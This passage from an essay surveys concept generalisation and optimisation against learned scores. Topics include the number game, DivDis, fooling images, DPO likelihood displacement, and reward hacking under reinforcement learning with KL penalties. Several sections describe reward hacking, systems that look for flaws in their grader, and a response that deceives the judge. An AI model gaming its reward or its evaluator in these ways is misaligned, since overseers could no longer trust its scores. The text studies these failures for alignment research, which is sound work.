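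They use this to defend people's tendency to test a rule by asking about cases it includes, which psychologists have often criticised. If most plausible rules are narrow, a random question will usually get the answer "no", which eliminates few of them. Asking about a case that the current rule includes makes "yes" more likely, bringing the odds of the two answers closer to even. If the current rule is too broad, some of these questions will get the answer "no", which supplies the negative examples that Gold's learner lacked.

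### Language models and the number game

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about numbers, dogs and burritos, so they might have learned human biases about concepts. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on Tenenbaum's number game, using 146 sets of one to four numbers and judgements from 606 people. As the sets grew, people increasingly followed the narrowest rule that fitted. After seeing 93, 43, 83 and 53, for instance, they accepted numbers ending in 3 and rejected most other odd numbers.

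The models showed little of this bias when asked directly. Llama-3-8B, a small model, accepted 85% of the numbers it was asked about, while people accepted 24%. GPT-4o could already identify the relevant facts about each number, but it gave narrow, human-like answers only when the prompt listed those facts, such as "ends with 3" or "is a power of 2", or included worked examples. Such prompts also show which kinds of rules to consider, so they supply part of the bias the models lacked.

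More recent models can still generalise more broadly than people. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 language models a large collection of psychology experiments. In one trial, a program had produced 15, 39 and 35, and participants judged whether it was likely to produce 41. Only 2 of 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in all ten of their runs, and their stated reason was that all the numbers were odd. There are only 13 odd numbers from 15 to 39, so by the size principle the examples are 57 times as likely under that rule as under "odd numbers below 100". A strong enough preference for short rules would outweigh that difference and favour the broader rule.

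Wu and colleagues chose this trial because people and models disagreed sharply on it, so it is not typical. But across the text experiments, the average squared correlation between the best model's answers and people's was 0.59, compared with 0.93 between people's answers and other people's. Models had improved much more slowly on this measure than on tests of mathematics and coding. A model that can explain the size principle well may still not apply it when judging a new case.

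### Peak shift

Negative examples can also change what a learner treats as the best example of a class. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking a key lit with greenish light of 550 nanometres. Some of the birds also learned that pecking at a slightly longer wavelength, such as 560, earned nothing. When Hanson tested all the birds on a range of colours, those trained only on 550 pecked most at 550, but those that had learned to discriminate pecked most at about 540. In this effect, which psychologists call peak shift, the birds preferred a colour that had never earned them a reward, on the side of 550 away from the unrewarded wavelength.

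Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation for such effects in 1937. Reward creates a tendency to respond that spreads to similar stimuli, the lack of reward creates an opposite tendency that also spreads, and the animal's behaviour reflects the difference. For example, suppose each tendency follows a bell curve and the second is half as strong:

response = exp(−(x − 550)²/450) − 0.5 exp(−(x − 560)²/450)

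This is largest at about 545, because moving left from 550 costs little of the first term and removes more of the second. (Simple subtraction can't be the whole story. It predicts a lower peak after discrimination training, and Hanson's birds pecked more at their new peak than the other birds did at 550.)

The formula has the same form as a radial-basis network with one positive and one negative example. Its response falls almost to zero by 500 nanometres, while the score of a linear classifier trained on the same two colours would keep rising without limit. Both score some inputs beyond the positive example higher than the example itself, but the formula does so only within a range limited by the spread of each tendency.

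Something similar happens to people's memories. Davis and Love (2010) taught people to sort items into contrasting categories and then asked them about the average member of each. People remembered the averages as further from the competing category than they were. They had seen enough of the members to describe a typical one correctly, but learning to tell the categories apart distorted the description.

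### Equally accurate, different elsewhere

Chance partly determines how a neural network handles cases that the labels leave open. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of altered photographs, such as pixelated ones. Classifiers for eye disease showed the same pattern on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

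D'Amour and colleagues introduce the problem with a model of an epidemic. At first, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of b − 1/D, where b is the number of people each case infects per day and D is how many days a case lasts. With b = 0.3 and D = 10 the rate is 0.2, and with b = 0.4 and D = 5 it is also 0.2. Data from the first weeks would fit both settings equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is

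1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = bD

and this is 30% for the first setting and 15% for the second. A forecaster who fitted the early data perfectly could still be wrong by a factor of two about the number of hospital beds needed.

Pretraining is a form of Mitchell's analogy with earlier learning. It narrows the choice a great deal, but the result still depends on the random seed used in pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues found that language models from different pretraining runs could do about equally well on a standard test after finetuning and still differ in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. The experiment with DINOv2 also showed that having good features doesn't determine which of them a classifier will use.

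### Hypotheses that disagree

Retrained copies of a network can differ, but they all share the same preference for simple features, so looking for inputs on which they disagree can miss a feature they all rely on. Lee, Yao and Finn removed every Waterbirds training image with an unusual combination of bird and background. Together, two separately trained networks were 34.8% accurate on the bird-background combination where they did worst. Using a few new labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, because both had learned the background.

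Their own method, DivDis, trains the hypotheses to differ. One network has two output layers, or heads, and both must fit the training labels. The network also sees unlabelled images from the setting where it will be used, including waterbirds on land. On these images, training minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which is zero when one prediction reveals nothing about the other. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could use the same feature as the other and reverse its answers on the new images. Another term in the loss stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled image.

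Someone then labels the images on which the heads differ most, and the system keeps the head that gets more of them right. With 16 such labels, accuracy on the worst combination rose to 82.4%. With only four, the system beat two methods that finetuned an ordinary network on 128 labels. In the test with digits and vehicles, a person could choose a head without any new labels, because a map of the pixels each head relied on showed that one used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

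Lee and colleagues had less success with CelebA, where DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender. A competing method reached 81.1% when the researchers chose its settings using labels for these combinations, but only 40.6% when they used average accuracy. DivDis therefore has an advantage mainly when nobody knows in advance which combinations a model will handle poorly.

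The method also depends on which unlabelled images are used. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the spurious ratio of a misleading rule as the share of inputs on which it agrees with the correct one. If birds and backgrounds agree on half of the unlabelled images, and the classes are equally common, then "classify by bird" and "classify by background" are statistically independent, which the training rewards. If they agree on 90%, the two rules are strongly related, and the penalty pushes the heads away from the pair an engineer wants. If the pool contains nothing like the 5-kilogram object, the training gives the heads no reason to disagree about where the concept of grapefruit ends.

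### Extending a concept when its features come apart

Stuart Armstrong, who raised the radioactive burrito objection, has since worked on what a system should do when it discovers such an ambiguity. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a system that earns rewards for pictures of smiling people, all of which have the word "happy" written on them, while the pictures of unsmiling people have "sad". The system does not need to distinguish the expression from the word until it gains the ability to change the text and can put "happy" on an unsmiling face. Armstrong calls this model splintering, and carrying the old concept over to the new situation concept extrapolation. He wants the system to detect the split and generate several candidates for what its reward could have meant.

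Generating candidate rules is hard because there are so many. In another of his examples, pictures of a 0 above a 0 have one label and pictures of a 1 above a 1 have another. A person sees two possible rules, one based on the top digit and one on the bottom, but every curve and edge of each digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds. Unlabelled pictures can narrow them down. A picture of a 0 above a 1 shows that the top and bottom digits can differ. If the left and right halves of a digit don't match in the unlabelled pictures, the system should consider a different pair of rules.

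Armstrong also hopes that a good model of the world will make the right candidate easy to find. A system trained on videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to produce such videos, since that rule fits the data perfectly. He believes that "make real people happy" would be among the next simplest explanations, far ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, so excluding the video rule would quickly lead to it. He has not proved this, and his mathematical framework is so general that he can easily construct cases where extrapolation works and others where it fails because there are too many candidates and a wrong choice does too much harm. He thinks that finding out which kind of case human values resemble is mainly a matter for experiments.

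Some concepts can reasonably be extended in more than one way. Armstrong points out that the everyday idea of temperature has two modern successors: a physical quantity defined through energy and entropy, and a neuroscientific account of how hot or cold something feels. Evidence can show that the two differ, but someone still has to decide which one a request for a warmer room refers to.

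## What happens when a system searches for the highest score

A fruit stall that sells only oranges and grapefruit never puts a 5-kilogram object in front of its grapefruit classifier, so the score that object would get hardly matters. But if a machine has to fetch the highest-scoring object in a warehouse, it will fetch the heaviest one, because the classifier gives heavier objects higher scores.

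The standard guarantee limits how often a classifier errs on random inputs from D, but the highest-scoring input is not a random one. In the bell-curve example, the highest-scoring of a million random positives would be at about x = 5.9, nearly five standard deviations above the average member. A search over all numbers would never stop, because the score keeps rising as x increases.

### Images made for a classifier

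Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran this kind of search on image classifiers in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015). They altered images by simulated evolution, or by following the gradient, to raise the score of a chosen class. Networks trained on handwritten digits or ImageNet gave confidence scores above 99% to images that no person could recognise. Some images looked like television static, and others were regular patterns containing a feature of the class, such as a baseball's red stitching on white without the ball. The stitching separates baseballs from the other classes, and training had not required the network to detect the rest of the ball. When the researchers retrained the digit classifier with the fooling images as an extra class, the search found new images that fooled it.

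Four years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues got the opposite result in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They also raised a class score by following the gradient, but they used an adversarially trained network. The resulting images were recognisable pictures of dogs, birds and other classes. They used the same classifier to fill in missing parts of photographs and turn sketches into more realistic images.

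So the images a classifier scores highly need not be static or stripes. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on patterns that a small change can erase, and the patterns it still relies on are closer to what people see. But the search in this experiment was limited. It began from a blurry random image with roughly the statistics of the chosen class and could move only a fixed distance from there. The result shows that raising the score changes an image in a sensible way near the data, but it doesn't show where an unlimited search would end.

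### The most face-like face

A dispute among alignment researchers in 2022 concerned the same difference. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, so that a machine whose goals left out a single component, such as boredom, might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose is obviously wrong, yet networks that learn to generate faces don't leave out noses. Almost none of the faces on the website This Person Does Not Exist have anything odd about their shape, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, but a network that learns from a great many examples makes smaller errors of a different kind.

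Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, answered, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". People disagreed about what he was asking for, because the website's system has two parts. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator learns to tell the generator's images from real photographs.

One reader took the request to be about the generator, whose random numbers follow a bell curve around zero. The reader set them all to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal face. That face need not be the most probable image, because the generator can turn some groups of similar numbers into very different images and others into nearly identical ones. Where researchers can compute the density of an image directly, maximising it gives poor results. The density model Glow, for example, gave its highest densities to images of a single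 colour. Another participant pointed out that the most probable essay under a language model would be a single word, or one word repeated if the score were adjusted for length.

Ege Erdil, a forecasting researcher, took the request to be about the discriminator. He argued that freezing the discriminator and searching for the image it rated most face-like would produce an unrealistic image, and that people avoid this technique because they know it fails. A participant who made the same prediction admitted not having tested it, but the fooling images make the prediction plausible for a discriminator with ordinary training.

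Both sides can be right, because they describe different operations. Grace's faces are samples, and a sampler produces each kind of face about as often as it appeared in the training data, so it rarely visits regions where its model is wrong. A maximiser goes to those regions whenever the model scores them too high. Good samples are therefore strong evidence that a network has learned what faces look like, but weak evidence about what would score highest under a score learned from the same faces.

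### Samplers with a target

Another reply was that nobody needs to maximise a score directly. A diffusion model can generate pictures that match a target by combining a model of realistic images with a classifier, and a diffusion planner can do the same with plans. The planner samples from something like p(plan | good outcome), so its output has to be plausible as well as highly rated. The participant who made this argument worried instead that the classifier might be too weak for the generator, in which case a request for a happy person might produce a realistic picture of a corpse.

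Engineers can adjust how much the classifier counts, and the bell-curve example shows what this does. Suppose that a generator has learned the positives exactly, and that engineers multiply its density by a power of the label probability:

guided density ∝ p(x | +) × p(+ | x)^w

| w | Most probable output | Density of positives there, relative to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 0.79 |
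| 100 | 2.46 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.41 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The generator limits how far the output can move, so even a weight of a million moves it only to 6.41. Without the generator there would be no limit. But each increase in w still raises the label probability and makes the output less typical. The defender of diffusion planners reported the same pattern in practice, where increasing the classifier's weight produced plans that scored higher but were less and less realistic.

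An opponent accepted that the generator prevents nightmarish faces but argued that it does so by trading quality for typicality. Little quality is lost when the target is a face and the model has seen many faces. The opponent predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce bad ones however engineers steered it. A model might likewise produce bad plans for something nobody has done before, because it would have no examples to learn from. Erdil made the related point that systems that imitate people can choose only among actions a person might have thought of.

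Even a sampler can be unsafe when mistakes do serious harm. Erdil guessed that one or two of a million generated faces would look very unrealistic. That rate is excellent for a website, where engineers can correct failures as they appear, but a good average guarantees little when a system's worst action does irreparable harm. Ronny Fernandez, who found Grace's argument about values persuasive, also accepted that people can judge a drawing of a face almost perfectly but can't always tell whether a plan had good results. For example, someone guarding a diamond might still see it on a screen after a thief had taken it.

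How much this matters depends on how hard real systems search. Grace argues that a machine can reliably bring about a result without looking for every possible way to do it. A household robot with a huge set of reflexes might tidy rooms well and never discover a strange new route to a high tidiness score. Alex Turner, who proposed the penalty on volume, objects to systems that choose plans in order to get a high grade. He compares a child who cares about working hard with a child who cares about what his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike at first, but as they grow more capable, only the second child has a reason to look for flaws in her judgement. Turner doesn't object to using grades during training to produce the first kind of child. But the two children get the same grades until their behaviour diverges, so training might produce either one.

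### What comparisons leave out

Developers of chatbots use learned scores on a large scale. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a response y₁ with reward r(y₁) beats a response y₂ with probability

p(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

This is the logistic function again, applied to the difference between two rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the result unchanged, just as adding a constant to every logit leaves softmax unchanged. This is harmless because it doesn't affect which response has the highest reward. The problem comes from responses that nobody compared with any others.

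Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes this easy to see. It skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, and let ref(y) be the probability under the reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. With σ for the logistic function, the loss for a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋ is

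loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y₊) / ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / ref(y₋))])

where β is a constant that engineers choose. Suppose that the reference model gives the preferred response and the rejected response a probability of 0.4 each, leaving 0.2 for everything else. Here are two models that training might produce:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else | Preferred ÷ rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
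| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 39 |
| B | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.96 | 39 |

With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 for the reference to 0.527 for both model A and model B. Model A is what the developers wanted, but model B hardly ever gives the response people preferred, and 96% of the time it produces something nobody rated.

*C2-DPO* (2025) attributes the problem to having two unknown probabilities but only one constraint. In this example, the preferred response could have any probability up to 0.975 and the ratio could still be 39. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls the problem "likelihood underdetermination" and adds that the training signal fades once the ratio is large enough, whatever the two probabilities are. If other parts of training have lowered the preferred response's probability, the loss then does not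 push it back up.

The missing information is about the other responses. DPO treats β log(π(y) / ref(y)) as the reward of y, apart from a constant for each prompt. Under this reward, model A predicts that people would choose something from "everything else" over the preferred response 48% of the time, and model B predicts 60%. Asking people to make that comparison would help decide between the models. Comparisons linking every possible response to the others would determine the whole model, because the probabilities must sum to one. But a single prompt has far too many possible responses for that, and a preference dataset typically compares two of them.

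### Where the probability goes

The equal losses show that DPO permits model B, and experiments show that training can move in that direction. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses. They produced it in about the simplest setting possible. In each run, they trained a language model on one prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with, using single-token preferred and rejected responses. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

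| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained most include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Across all the runs, the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. Sometimes the lost probability went to another spelling of the same word, which is harmless. But when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, it often went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

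Razin and colleagues explain this through the geometry of the last layer. A language model computes a list of numbers h from the text so far, and the logit of each token is the product of h with that token's own weights. One DPO step moves h in the direction of the preferred token's weights minus the rejected token's weights. Take an invented model with two features, where the first measures how negative a word is:

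| Token | Weights | Change in logit for a step of size 0.5 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (3, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Never | (4, 0) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Yes | (−3, 1) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The direction is (3, 1) − (4, 0) = (−1, 1). "Never" is more negative than "No", so the step that separates them makes the model less negative, and "Yes" gains more than either. The loss still falls, because "No" goes from 17 times as likely as "Never" to 46 times as likely. What distinguishes "No" from "Never" is almost the opposite of what makes a word mean no, so the difference between weights that separate and patterns that describe now affects the model's own behaviour.

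For longer responses, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give the condition in terms of gradients. Let g₊ be the direction in which a change to the weights most increases log π(y₊), and let g₋ be the same for y₋. A small step lowers the probability of the preferred response when

g₊ · g₋ > g₊ · g₊

This requires the two directions to be similar and g₋ to be longer. They also tracked how the probabilities of different answers changed as a small model learned to answer 11 × 12. Training raised the probability of the correct answers in the data and lowered that of the wrong answers listed there. It also raised the probability of the answer that was most probable before training, which was wrong and which they had left out of the data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same tendency for probability to concentrate on outputs that are already probable.

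Similar pairs are common in the data that developers use. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) quote a pair from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, in which the preferred answer was "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one was "Dan got coke out of the cooler". In another pair, both answers were "Female."

Displacement is often harmless, since many developers have used DPO successfully, but safety training was an exception. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chatbots that already refused most unsafe requests to refuse more of them. They had each chatbot write two responses to every request and marked refusals as better than answers. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the training compared one refusal with another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from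 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal was the training's only goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

### Repairs that use more than the ratio

Several groups have changed the loss so that it depends on the preferred response's own probability. The simplest change adds a constant multiple of −log π(y₊). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the developers of Llama used such a term. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's part of the loss by a number slightly below 1.

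Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that plain DPO can bring its loss towards its minimum of zero just by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, even if the preferred response becomes no more likely. Their method, Bounded DPO, replaces π(y₋) in the loss with a mixture of π(y₋) and ref(y₋). The mixture can't fall to zero, which limits how much suppressing the rejected response can reduce the loss.

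We compare these losses on the example using β = 0.1, a weight of 1 on the added log probability, a penalty strength of 5 for DPO-Positive, a multiplier of 0.9 for DPO-Shift, and an equal mixture for Bounded DPO.

| Loss | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| DPO with added log probability | 1.609 | 0.775 | 3.771 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.527 | 1.170 |
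| DPO-Shift | 0.693 | 0.539 | 0.552 |
| Bounded DPO | 0.693 | 0.630 | 0.778 |

All four repairs rank A above B. Three of them also rank B below no training, while DPO-Shift still ranks it above. Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a smaller multiplier raises the preferred response's probability further but leaves a smaller gap between the two responses.

The other repairs have drawbacks too. Cho and colleagues found that, with common settings, the added log probability contributes at least ten times as much as DPO to the gradient on the preferred response, so the model mostly learns to imitate the preferred responses and can drift far from the reference model. DPO-Positive can still reach its minimum loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, as long as the preferred response keeps some probability. Cho and colleagues also prove that under Bounded DPO with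 an equal mixture, the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability, provided that training uses a single pair and the loss falls steadily.

On IFEval, a test of following instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.7 after DPO, 73.5 with the added log probability, 72.5 with DPO-Positive and 74.3 with Bounded DPO. These differences are small, and Cho and colleagues ran each experiment once.

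Choosing better comparisons can work as well as changing the loss. Razin and colleagues ranked their training pairs by how similar the model's internal activations were for the two responses, and kept the least similar 5%. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate, whereas adding the log probability to the loss only kept it from falling. The model can learn what a refusal is by comparing one with a harmful answer, while comparing two refusals teaches it only how they differ.

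Models A and B rank the pair equally well, so developers who check only how well a model ranks held-out pairs will miss the problem. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that high accuracy on these pairs doesn't show that the generated responses have improved, because both responses in a pair may have become less likely.

### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

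A separate reward model avoids this problem because it doesn't share weights with the model that writes the responses. It also scores every possible response, including those unlike any that people compared. Training then searches for responses that score well. When the score rises while the real quality falls, researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested how well reward models work when the prompts come from a different collection than the comparisons used to train them. They searched for high-scoring responses with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses (up to 405) and keeps the one with the highest reward. They used a larger reward model trained on the new collection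 in place of human judges.

Two existing methods for preventing reward hacking each failed one of the tests. The first trains the reward model to generate text as well as score it. It improved quality under reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n sampling the larger model's ratings fell as n grew. The second, ODIN, learns separate scores for quality and length. It led to a modest improvement in best-of-n sampling but a decline under reinforcement learning.

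Zhang and colleagues did better by training one network on both comparisons and ratings of separate attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The larger model's ratings rose in both tests, even when the search used only the score learned from comparisons. They argue that training on ratings forces the network to represent differences in quality that it doesn't need for choosing between two responses. Ratings give some information about how good a response is, so they supply part of what comparisons leave unspecified inside the class.

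The evidence is limited because the language model had only 2 billion parameters and the stand-in for human judges is also a learned score, with regions that no data cover. Choosing the best of 405 responses is also a mild search compared with long training, but two methods designed to prevent reward hacking still failed under it once the prompts changed.

### What closeness to a reference model buys

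Developers who use reinforcement learning usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

objective = average reward − λ × KL(π, ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y) / ref(y)) over the trained model's responses. In the DPO example, it is 0.46 for model A and 1.41 for model B, so an explicit KL penalty distinguishes them even though the DPO loss does not.

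The model that maximises this objective is

π(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a sampler with a target, like the diffusion planner, and λ sets how much the target counts.

In a simple example of the penalty's effect, each response is described by one number x, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model. The reward is x, and the true quality is x − 0.2x². The two have a correlation of 0.96 on responses from the reference model, so the reward model looks excellent. Training with penalty λ moves the average x from 0 to 1/λ.

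| λ | KL | Gain in reward | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | −10 |

Moderate search improves the responses, but stronger search undoes the gain and then makes them far worse, while the reward keeps rising. The best λ depends on how quality diverges from reward beyond the ordinary responses, where the comparisons contain almost no information. The penalty limits the damage from this unspecified region, but someone still has to judge how far to search, preferably by checking new responses during training.

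A small KL also does not rule out a rare disaster. KL is an average, whereas Taylor's bits of unnaturalness measure the largest relative increase in any single output's probability. Suppose that one response in ten million from the reference model is seriously harmful. Best-of-405 sampling has a KL of about 5 and makes no response more than 405 times as likely, so the risk stays below 0.005%. Another model with the same KL could give a seriously harmful response 35% of the time.

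Training could easily produce such a model. With λ = 0.1, scoring the harmful responses 1.55 higher than all the others is enough, because exp(1.55/0.1) is about 5 million. That gap is not extreme, since under the Bradley–Terry formula people would choose the higher-scored response 82% of the time. If the reward model's scores all lie within a range R, no response becomes more than exp(R/λ) times as likely, so limiting the scores and keeping λ large provides a guarantee of Taylor's kind. There is no such guarantee when scores keep rising linearly, as those of ReLU networks can far from their data.

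Penalizing distance from the reference model also discourages good responses that the reference model rarely gives. To produce a one-in-a-million kind of response every time, a model needs a KL of at least log(1,000,000), or 13.8. This minimum is the same for a brilliant proof as for a way of deceiving the judge, because it depends only on how often the reference model gives that kind of response.
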